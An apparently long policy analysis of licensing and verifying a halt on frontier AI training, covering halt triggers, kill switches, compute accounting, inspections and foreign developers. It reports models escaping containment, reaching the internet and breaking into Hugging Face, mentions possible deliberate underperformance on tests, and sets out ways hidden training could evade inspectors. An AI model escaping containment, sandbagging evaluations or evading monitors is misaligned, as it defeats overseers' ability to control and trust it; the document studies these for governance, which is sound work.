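False alarms matter more if one developer's failed test stops everyone. Suppose a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing, and each developer submits four models a year. With three developers, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. With twenty, it is 98%, and the halts would soon lose credibility. This is an advantage of having few licensees, although a second independent test would provide much of the same benefit. If a halt required a model to fail both tests, the chances would drop to about 3% and 18%, but the second test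 would add some delay.

Tests can also miss danger. AI Futures Project warns that companies might make their models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research skill. It thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by training the model further on such tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

Incidents are harder to dispute as grounds for a halt. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. An authority that relies on incidents has to learn of them quickly. California gives developers fifteen days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and New York will give them 72 hours. A licence could require a report within an hour.

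Of these triggers, only a risk estimate addresses the danger itself. AI Futures Project suggests that independent assessors could estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and that the government could require each company to keep that risk below, for example, 1% a month. The 1% figure is based on there being three frontier companies. If their risks are independent, three companies at the limit create a combined risk of about 3% a month. Twenty would create about 18%, so the limit for each would have to be far lower.

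But nobody can measure such a risk the way engineers measure metal fatigue. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gave no numerical estimates of risk in its first report on several companies. Companies would press the assessors for low numbers, and a government could press for a high number against a company it disliked. AI Futures Project accepts both objections and points out that a limit on compute would be harder to abuse because it would treat every company alike. With only three licensees, a minister might be strongly tempted to single one out.

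Setting a date for the halt avoids these arguments but gives developers time to prepare. They could rush through their largest training runs before that date, or stockpile training data to use afterwards.

Licensing helps with every trigger except the date, because the authority can make tests and reports a condition of the licence. The licensee also agrees in advance that a particular result will suspend the licence. Officials acting against an unlicensed company would first have to obtain the evidence, perhaps from a whistleblower, and then persuade a court that it met a legal standard written for another purpose.

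### Why "stop training" is not enough

An order that simply tells developers to stop training would most obviously cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. A developer could stop pre-training and still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well. The developer might describe this work as maintaining a product.

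Researchers could also keep testing new training methods in small experiments. A hundred 10^23 FLOP experiments use as much compute as one 10^25 FLOP run, but each experiment falls far below the licensing threshold that ControlAI proposed. Finished models could also write practice problems and solutions to train their successors. In a record of chip use, this data generation would look much like answering customers, since both are inference.

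The hardest activity to classify is a company's internal use of AI models to write code, plan experiments and analyse results. This does not train a model directly, but it speeds up the company's other work. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

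Anthropic's own restraint that month shows that a halt's effect depends heavily on which activities it covers. The company postponed pre-training of its next models from November to January at the earliest. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used its forecasting model to estimate that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. He thought the model's estimate was slightly too low.

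Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on improving future models for fourteen days after training it, though safety work could continue. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic always followed this rule, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Comparing the waiting period with the postponement is a little unfair, since the waiting period would apply repeatedly and the postponement happened once. The estimates also rest on very uncertain modeling assumptions. Even so, an order that covered only pre-training could leave most progress unaffected.

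Amodei's proposed law would set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it. Lifland thinks a 60-to-90-day wait would be useful but too short.

### A rule about where the compute goes

An order could list what a developer's chips may still do, rather than everything the developer must stop. The simplest option from the AI Futures Project is to require frontier companies to use their chips only for inference for outside customers and leave the rest idle. Companies would keep earning money from existing models, and inspectors would not have to decide whether an experiment counted as training.

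AI Futures Project describes several ways around the rule. Companies could generate training data to use once the halt ended. Their engineers could keep making inference more efficient without using any compute for research. An outside customer could use a company's model to produce training data and sell it back to the company. Or the company could save its customers' conversations and train on them later. To close the last two loopholes, companies would have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on anything kept from serving customers, and embedded evaluators would check that they kept the promise.

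The rule would also stop safety research that needs compute. AI Futures Project would like to exempt this research but thinks regulators would struggle to distinguish it from capabilities work. It therefore treats the full halt as a stopgap and offers three other options for pacing.

- Companies would devote at least 70% of their compute, for example, to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results and code they would normally have to publish. A company would have little reason to hide capabilities work in the safety share, because its competitors could read the results.
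- Companies could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. Newer models would reach the public before they helped to build their successors.
- Each company would have to stay below a maximum level of risk, as estimated by outside assessors.

AI Futures Project believes the government could impose pacing on American companies today with almost no preparation, though some versions might need an act of Congress. It is plausible that the simplest rule would need so little preparation. The claim that the government already has the legal authority is weaker, since no power now in force plainly covers such a rule. A licence could include the rule from the start, as the conditions that apply during a halt, and licensees could rehearse it.

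The number of developers matters less here than how similar they are. Under this rule, a company with a large business serving customers could keep most of its chips running profitably, while a new licensee with no product would have to turn off nearly all of its chips and could go out of business.

### Deadlines and appeals

Developers can use any notice before a halt to finish a training run or generate data. An emergency pause therefore needs to begin immediately, at least for training, while services that hospitals or power companies rely on might be given more time. Anthropic's response in June shows that a company can withdraw its models from customers within about a day.

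A halt order that takes effect quickly needs a quick appeal process, and aviation law offers a model. If the FAA suspends an operator's certificate and the operator appeals, the suspension normally doesn't take effect until the appeal is decided. If the FAA declares an emergency, the suspension applies immediately. The operator then has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether the emergency is real. The board must rule on that request within five days and decide the whole appeal within sixty.

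An unlicensed company would instead ask a federal judge to block the order while the case continued. That could also happen within days, and the government might well lose if it had used an old statute for a new purpose. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls under any system, because the science of assessing AI risk is still poor.

If there were only three licensees, one successful appeal would let that developer resume training while its two rivals stayed suspended. A statute could prevent this by sending all appeals to one court and requiring it to uphold or lift all the suspensions together. The statute would also have to settle whether a wrongly suspended licensee could claim compensation.

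### The pause on gain-of-function research

The US government has already ordered a halt to one dangerous kind of research, and had trouble defining what the order covered. On 17 October 2014, the Obama administration paused new federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a virus new or stronger abilities. The pause applied to work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread among them through the air. A series of safety lapses at federal laboratories that summer, including the possible exposure of staff to live anthrax, was the immediate trigger, though none of the lapses came from the paused experiments.

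The order initially affected 21 projects. Their funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), knew who ran each one and could contact them all, much as an AI authority could contact a few licensees. Officials could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security, and they exempted ten projects over the next three years. Some of the exempted scientists were adapting the MERS virus to infect mice in order to test vaccines and treatments. The order's definition was probably too wide, since nearly half the projects were later exempted, although the exemptions may also show that the system worked as intended.

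The government's power came from its funding. It could withhold new grants, but it could only ask scientists to pause work that was already funded. It had no such power over privately funded laboratories, or over foreign laboratories that took no American money. A licensing requirement for AI training would cover private companies.

A licence would not have settled the arguments over definitions. In 2016 NIH officials asked whether the pause covered a project by EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that was making hybrid bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and the NIH agreed on condition that the researchers stop and report immediately if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021, four years after the pause ended, the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly. EcoHealth replied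 that it had reported its data in 2018.

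## Stopping the training runs and checking that they have stopped

Ending one training run is easy, because large runs already stop often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a model on up to 16,384 chips, reports 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, about one every three hours. Most were hardware faults. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else needed to continue the run, so an engineer can end a run with one command and lose only the work done since the last save.

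Stopping everything a company is running is harder, because somebody has to find every job (a program running on the company's chips). A large developer may have thousands running at once, some of them on rented machines. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that large models run across data centres around the world and that a company may not control all of them. Engineers also design these systems to survive failures, so the software that assigns jobs to chips often restarts a job that has failed. A halt has to reach that software too, or the run may restart.

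The developer then has to secure its checkpoints, because anyone with a checkpoint and enough chips could continue the training run elsewhere. It could put them in storage that opens only with two keys, one held by an inspector. The inspector could also record a hash of each file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. If the hashes still match when the halt ends, nobody has altered those copies, though somebody may have trained another copy.

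If the order covers small experiments and the use of AI models in research, finding forbidden jobs one by one would take too long. The company could instead block every job on its research chips except those on an approved list. The list would have to include customer services. It might also have to include fine-tuning, which many developers sell to customers who want a model trained a little further on their own data. Because fine-tuning is a form of training, the order would have to specify whether it may continue.

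### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped parts of its own work twice in 2026. In July, some of its models got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In early August, the company decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the break-in the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon opened a restricted route for executing code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued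 while the largest planned run stayed on hold. The announcement doesn't mention any pause in pre-training.

On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, and safety research was first in the queue. So even a willing company with full access to its own records needed weeks to sort its jobs into safe and unsafe. A licensing authority could ask each licensee to sort its jobs in advance and keep the sorting up to date.

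The break-in also led OpenAI to monitor its models more closely, since until then it had not monitored every training and inference run that used tools. Under the new rules, the most serious alerts went to the safety, security and research teams. If they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varied a lot between workloads.

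A real incident tested these arrangements a month later, on 20 September, when a research model reached the public internet from a training environment that OpenAI had meant to keep closed. According to Stan, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful contact, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times as long as the August rule allowed for the most serious cases. In that time, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would do 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the 10^24 FLOP threshold in several proposals.

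The pause that followed was wider than the one in August. It covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It did not cover less capable models or, apparently, the products customers already used. OpenAI said it would resume after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing. It abandoned the run involved in the incident and planned to start a new one. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company also expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

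Outsiders had trouble establishing even when the pauses began and ended. OpenAI described the August suspension in the past tense, while ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company "would pause" some training. OpenAI dates the second pause from 20 September to 1 October, but KQED's report put the decision on 25 September, hours after the company had disclosed other incidents. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. If OpenAI's dates are right, anyone relying on these reports learned of the pause five days late and of its end three weeks late. That would be far too slow for a rival that had promised to stop only while OpenAI did.

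### What OpenAI built afterwards

KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models had restarted, and that frontier training was now cut off from the internet. In November OpenAI said that a job would stop automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet.

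OpenAI also built a central stop system, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including the task attempts that reinforcement learning depends on. It halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

The 35 seconds and the two and a half hours measure different things. The 35 seconds run from the decision to stop the job, while the September delay ran from the alert and included whatever time staff spent working out what was happening and what to do. A faster switch would not shorten that time.

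Control Room also stops model output, which pre-training doesn't depend on, so a company would need a separate mechanism to end a pre-training run. It could probably do this almost as quickly through the software that assigns its computing jobs. A halt order covering all frontier training would have to require both mechanisms, and inspectors would have to test both.

Politicians disagree about who should control such a switch. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, the Homeland Security secretary could order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 18 September telling state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works. OpenAI's automatic stop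 failed two days later, so regular checks seem sensible. A licensing authority could also require a direct connection to each licensee's stop system. The authority would then not have to wait for the company to act, but the connection would be an attractive target for hackers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would also produce a current list of such runs, which inspectors checking a halt could compare with what the chips were doing.

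### How others could confirm a halt

Nearly everything the public knows about the two pauses comes from OpenAI. Rivals asked to stop at the same time would want better evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods of getting such evidence by how much cooperation they need. Some, such as satellite images, need little or none. Inspections need the consent of the suspected state, and other methods depend on rules about the chips.

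The most direct way to check that training has stopped is to place an evaluator inside the company. An embedded evaluator could read the list of running jobs, follow up alerts and ask engineers what they were working on. In September, an embedded evaluator might have learned of OpenAI's problem within about fifteen minutes. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit embedded evaluators are voluntary, so either company could narrow the access or end it, perhaps just when it wanted to resume training. Under a licence, narrowing or ending access could be a breach that leads to the company's automatic suspension.

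An evaluator still sees mostly what the company's systems show. Compute accounting helps check those systems. An inspector starts with the number of chips and the hours they were available, then asks the company to explain how it used all of that time, because any unexplained hours might have gone to a hidden run.

Small accounting errors can conceal a lot of training. Suppose a company has a million chips and its accounts balance to within 1%. The missing 1% is 10,000 chips. If each can perform 10^15 operations a second and uses 40% of that capacity for useful work, together they would do about 10^25 FLOP in a month, enough to reach the licensing threshold that ControlAI proposed.

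Inspectors could also check chips at random. If a hidden run uses 1% of the chips, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them. If it uses 0.1%, inspectors need about 3,000. This works only if each check reveals what the chip is really doing and the company can't switch the job off when it sees an inspector coming.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes building software into chips that would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Inspectors could later ask the developer to show how training had produced those weights, and could repeat parts of that training to check. During a halt, they could use a simpler test and compare two snapshots of the same model taken a week apart. If the weights were identical, the chip had probably been running the model for customers, but if they had changed, somebody had been training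 it. The inspectors would have to trust the chip's software, which the company would have a motive to tamper with.

Power and network measurements show less about the content of the work but are harder to fake. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in unison between calculating and exchanging results, so the data centre's power use rises and falls with each cycle and heavy traffic passes between the chips. Serving many separate customers produces a more irregular pattern and needs much less traffic between distant machines. An inspector could also limit the capacity of the cables between groups of chips, so that they could serve customers but not easily train a large model.

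These signals are getting weaker because much of reinforcement learning resembles ordinary inference and researchers are learning to train with less communication. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, matched conventional training in one experiment while exchanging 500 times less data. A strict halt avoids part of the problem. If the order keeps research chips switched off, an inspector only has to check that they draw almost no power, not work out what they are calculating.

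None of these instruments can detect a plan. Researchers who refine a new training method on paper, or prepare to restart somewhere else, leave little trace in chip records. Interviews might reveal this work, especially if inspectors ask several people the same questions separately, and whistleblowers might report it unprompted. Both depend on people knowing about the violation, and fewer people may know as AI systems do a growing share of the work. If each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the probability of at least one report is 64% with fifty people but only 10% with five.

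| Method | Readiness | For a domestic regulator | For a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Usable now, if enough skilled people are available | A licence can require them | Access would look like espionage |
| Compute accounting | Companies keep records, but need a common standard | Can demand logs and cloud bills | Needs a treaty and a way to check the records |
| Power measurement | Usable now | Can read meters inside the site | Can see heat and construction from above |
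| Network measurement | Needs development | Can install devices on the cables | Needs consent and devices both sides trust |
| Snapshots from chips | At the research stage | Can require the software | Both sides must trust the chip |
| Interviews | Usable now | Can compel answers and punish lies | Needs private access to staff |
| Whistleblowers | Usable now, but unpredictable | Can protect and reward them | Depends on defectors and intelligence |

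Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that combines several of these methods. It would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so even at full speed they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on larger clusters without missing much. The agreement would also monitor chip production, protect whistleblowers and allow inspections of suspicious sites. For restricted research, where counting chips helps little, it would rely more on interviews and intelligence. Many of these measures are meant to find undeclared chips, and a halt among known licensees would not by itself require that search.

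### Inspectors from a rival state

A domestic regulator can get a search warrant and send inspectors wherever the licence allows. Questions from a rival state's inspectors would arouse suspicion. If they could see as much of a frontier developer's work as an employee does, they would learn training methods worth billions of dollars and could take that knowledge home. The host would therefore want to show that training had stopped without revealing those methods.

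Arms control offers a precedent. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, let each side keep up to thirty inspectors beside one of the other's missile plants for as long as thirteen years. At Votkinsk in Russia, the Americans checked vehicles leaving the plant that were large enough to carry a banned missile. They could sometimes take images of the contents, but they did not have free access to the production halls.

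The equivalent for a data centre would be to measure the power and data passing in and out. Inspectors could use these measurements to confirm that a site had shut down. If it was still serving customers, they would need instruments deeper inside, and each side would have to be confident that the other had not built a spying device into them. Instruments that both rivals can trust are probably the least ready part of verification. A halt that shut whole sites would rely on them much less than one that allowed some uses of a chip and forbade others, but it would leave more of the expensive machinery idle.

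Interviews also work less well across borders. In Iraq in early 2003, many scientists would talk to United Nations inspectors only with an official present or a tape recorder running. Whistleblowers may take years to come forward, and an AI halt might end or fail long before then. After joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections, the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected.

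### Fewer inspectors, larger operations

Licensing only a few developers reduces some of this work. Each developer has its own job scheduler, security rules and terminology, which an inspection team has to learn. If watching one company around the clock takes 20 people, watching three takes 60 and watching 20 takes 400. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and frontier companies can pay them more than a regulator can. Rival countries might also accept foreign inspectors more readily at three sites than at 30.

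The saving is smaller than those figures suggest, because a larger company needs a larger team. Cutting the number of licensees also doesn't necessarily cut the number of chips or data centres. The number of random checks needed depends on the hidden run's share of all the chips. An inspector looking for 1,000 hidden chips among a million needs about 3,000 checks, whether the chips belong to three companies or twenty.

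Having few licensees can even be a disadvantage for compute accounting. In the earlier example, one company with a million chips could hide a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP within a 1% accounting error. If ten companies each had 100,000 chips, each could hide only 1,000 chips within the same percentage error. A cheat would then need ten months to do the same amount of training, unless it conspired with other companies to pool their hidden chips. The authority could compensate by demanding more exact accounts from larger licensees, but it would have to keep tightening the permitted error as they grew.

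Inspectors stationed inside a company can still miss something serious. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion through trades by its chief investment office, mostly in London. The New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners worked inside the bank, but none in that office's premises in London or New York. The examiners had mostly gone where they expected the risks to be. Evaluators at a frontier developer with hundreds of research teams would face the same difficulty, and a company that wanted to cheat during a halt would train its model in a team with no evaluator.

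Inspectors who stay in one place may also grow too friendly with the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can serve at one plant, partly for this reason. An AI authority with three licensees would have few other companies to rotate its inspectors to, and the inspectors might hope for a job at one of the three.

A training run that inspectors miss also does more damage when there are few licensees. Each of the three would have enough chips and expertise to advance the frontier alone while its two closest rivals had stopped training, whereas a single cheat among twenty smaller developers would probably advance more slowly. Having few licensees makes it cheaper to put good inspectors in place, but the authority should spend most of the saving on watching each licensee more thoroughly.

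### Why nobody can verify that weights are gone

Some people might want a halt to include deleting a dangerous model as well as stopping its training. An inspector can watch a company delete a file but cannot know that no other copy exists. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive about the size of a stick of chewing gum. A ten-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, could send it elsewhere in less than half an hour.

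Nuclear disarmament is easier to verify than the deletion of model weights. When South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, inspectors could compare the enriched uranium it still had with records of how much it had produced. The records might have been false, but nobody could copy the uranium. A company that has deleted 99 copies of a model's weights may have made 100, and inspectors have no equivalent total to check against.

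Inspectors can more realistically watch the chips on which a model would have to run, though this works best for large-scale use. Running a copy for a few users takes little hardware. If engineers compressed each of the trillion weights to half a byte, the model would take up 500 gigabytes and fit on seven H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, with a little room to spare. Seven chips is well below the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' agreement.

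A halt leaves capability at the level developers have already reached. If a dangerous model exists by then, the authority has to guard its weights and restrict its use for as long as the danger lasts, even if every training run has verifiably stopped. OpenAI ended one model's training when it decided not to resume the run from September, but that decision gave outsiders no way to confirm what had happened to the weights.

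## Developers outside the licensing scheme

A halt among licensees delays more capable models only until a developer outside the scheme catches up with them. As of December 2026, the outsiders closest to catching up are Chinese companies. American regulators can't order them to stop, and several publish their model weights, which anyone can build on. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three frontier champions, while China has dozens of strong developers that take turns in the lead. An international scheme that licensed one or two of the Chinese developers would still leave most of them outside.

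### How far behind the Chinese developers are

Evaluators usually measure the gap in months, by finding the American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and comparing their release dates. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which results to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, similarly reports that models with downloadable weights lagged by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones.

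Newer models have come somewhat closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Beijing company's model, released in June, matched an OpenAI model from the previous December overall and an Anthropic model from February at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The gap may be widening again. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) puts the lag at possibly up to nine months and mentions export controls and a crackdown on copying among the pressures on Chinese developers.

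*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. That doesn't necessarily contradict the other figures, because gaining a few percentage points on a hard test can take months of work.

Most of these estimates are close to AI Futures Project's August estimate of a four-to-eight-month American lead. But the tests mostly compare released models, so they leave out models that developers in either country keep for internal use.

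### What a halt would do to the gap

The current gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show how long a halt could last. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that it is more important to ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into a part built on China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States through routes such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one).

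Developers often distil their own models, but Anthropic accuses four Chinese companies of secretly distilling Claude. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's figures, which total at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the four companies, MiniMax, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores can't separate those advances from the effects of copying.

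AI Futures Project roughly estimates that if American developers halted, China would need about a year to catch up, about twice as long as Scher and colleagues suggested for the same case. That is longer than the present lead because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil and fewer new American algorithms to borrow. AI Futures Project expects the United States would resume training if China came close to overtaking it, so a purely American halt could last about a year at most, however few developers were licensed.

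Copying could shorten that year, because a halt on training leaves existing models on sale, and outsiders could keep distilling them until they came close to the frozen frontier. AI Futures Project's simplest halt rule might make this easier, because companies could use their chips only to serve outside customers and would be eager to find more of them. A licence could require strict checks on who those customers are. Distillation is much less useful for passing the frontier than for catching up to it, since the copier has no stronger model to learn from.

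Theft would be worse, because an outsider who stole a leading model's weights would catch up immediately. AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against state hackers. It argues that the United States could end up with a larger lead if these companies slowed down and used the time to improve security than if they kept racing. Having few licensees helps prevent theft, since the authority has fewer networks to protect.

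### How long a smaller outsider would need

If the United States and China both halt, the outsider closest to the frontier might be a hidden project, or a company in a state that never joined, with far less compute than the licensees. It can still catch up, because better algorithms let it do more with the same chips. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

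Let *f* be the outsider's compute as a fraction of the compute behind the frozen frontier, and let algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year. If the outsider's compute stays fixed, it catches up when *g*ᵗ = 1/*f*, which takes

*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*) years.

An outsider with one hundredth of the compute needs about 4.2 years to make up the difference if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, and about 1.1 years if they improve 60-fold a year.

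| The outsider's position | Catch-up time at 3-fold a year | Catch-up time at 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the compute, fixed | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| One hundredth, fixed | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| One thousandth, fixed | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| One hundredth, doubling every year | 2.6 years | 1 year |
| One hundredth, fixed, while research restrictions halve the pace of algorithmic progress | 8.4 years | 2.2 years |

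In the last row, a year's worth of algorithmic progress takes two years, so the wait doubles. To get the same delay by taking away chips, governments would have to cut the outsider from one hundredth of the compute to one ten-thousandth. Taking away nine tenths of its chips would add 2.1 years at the slow end of the range and only seven months at the fast end. *The Closing Window* similarly concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

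Progress might slow during a halt even without a ban on research, because licensees would stop many of their experiments and small unlicensed developers can't run many large ones. But AI systems that can do research might speed progress up again, and unlicensed developers may already have such systems.

The calculation also assumes that the outsider trains its model from scratch. It could instead download an open-weight model and train it further. If the remaining work took a tenth of the compute used to train a frontier model, an outsider with a hundredth of that compute would be short by a factor of ten rather than a hundred. It would need 2.1 years or seven months to close that gap, as in the first row.

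The models available for download are already strong. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers placed its hacking ability significantly below that of the newest frontier models. But even a model some way behind the frontier can be dangerous. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

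AISI points out that nobody can withdraw or monitor an open-weight model after its release. Every developer outside the scheme would therefore still have the best open-weight model published before a halt, plus any that outsiders released later. An authority that expected to order a halt would have good reason to restrict such releases beforehand, including those by developers whose models were too far behind to need a training licence.

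### Chips that the authority cannot find

How much compute an outsider can get depends on how well governments can track chips. *The Closing Window* is fairly optimistic about tracking future chips. A few factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Governments could count new chips as they left those factories. Counting would become much harder if more countries acquired the machines, so *The Closing Window* recommends export controls to keep the supply chain narrow. A completely new way of making chips would probably take decades to mature.

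Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder. Most AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres, and most of the chips are in the United States, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. Smuggled chips may leave no sales records. Even a state that joined the scheme might refuse to let foreign inspectors count the chips in its military data centres.

Authorities could know where 99% of the world's chips were and still miss enough chips for a large training run. Ten thousand hidden chips can do about 10^25 FLOP a month, so they would reach 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. That is a hundred times the 10^24 FLOP limit in several proposals. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. A large factory can use that much, so power use alone might not expose the project.

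A hidden project also needs skilled researchers. *The Closing Window* notes that relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so other governments might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. This safeguard will weaken as AI systems take over more of the research.

### Training that stays under the limits

An outsider could also spread a training run over many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors monitor. Under the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' agreement, a project with 10,000 chips would need 625 clusters. Training across them would be slow and awkward, but methods such as DiLoCo greatly reduce the data the sites have to exchange.

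*The Closing Window* suggests that governments could limit the memory in unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies search for unmonitored training projects. They could also lower the 16-chip limit, but inspectors would then have to visit many more small companies and university laboratories. A skilled adversary might disguise its traffic, so intelligence agencies would have to do much of the searching.

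Better algorithms would eventually make even one small cluster dangerous. Sixteen H100s now need two years to train a 10^24 FLOP model. After a year of 60-fold algorithmic progress, they could train an equally capable one in 12 days. If progress were 3-fold a year, they could do it in 27 days after three years. The authority would have to keep lowering its threshold, and controlling compute would no longer work if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments might, with difficulty, recover control of scattered chips.

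A change in how developers train AI could also increase the number of frontier developers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that regulators were counting on a few large companies they could track, and that many more might produce frontier models if capability stopped depending on huge pre-training runs. Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason for longer. Three American companies still make the strongest public models, so Caputo's warning has not come true at the frontier. It looks more accurate for models a few months behind, which many Chinese developers now make.

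### Whether licences add anything to control of chips

A sceptic could accept all this and conclude that licensing seems to add little to chip controls. If officials know where the chips are and can switch them off, a developer without a licence can't train a frontier model. If they don't know where the chips are, a developer willing to break the law can ignore the licensing rules.

Defenders of licensing can reply that it channels chips to known sites. If manufacturers could deliver large orders only to licensed sites, any other large order would be a warning sign, and officials would have clear legal grounds to block the sale or seize the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument, comparing limits built into the hardware, systems for tracing chips, and regulation to the legs of a tripod, which is liable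 to collapse without any one of them.

The reply is a good argument for licensing data centres but a much weaker one for licensing only a few developers. ControlAI's compute licence would put large clusters under supervision while letting any number of developers rent time on them. *The Closing Window* similarly recommends that small buyers rent chips from large cloud companies instead of owning them. Limiting the number of developers would leave fewer buyers with a legitimate reason to own a training cluster. But cloud companies would still need enormous numbers of chips to serve customers, and smugglers could divert some of those.

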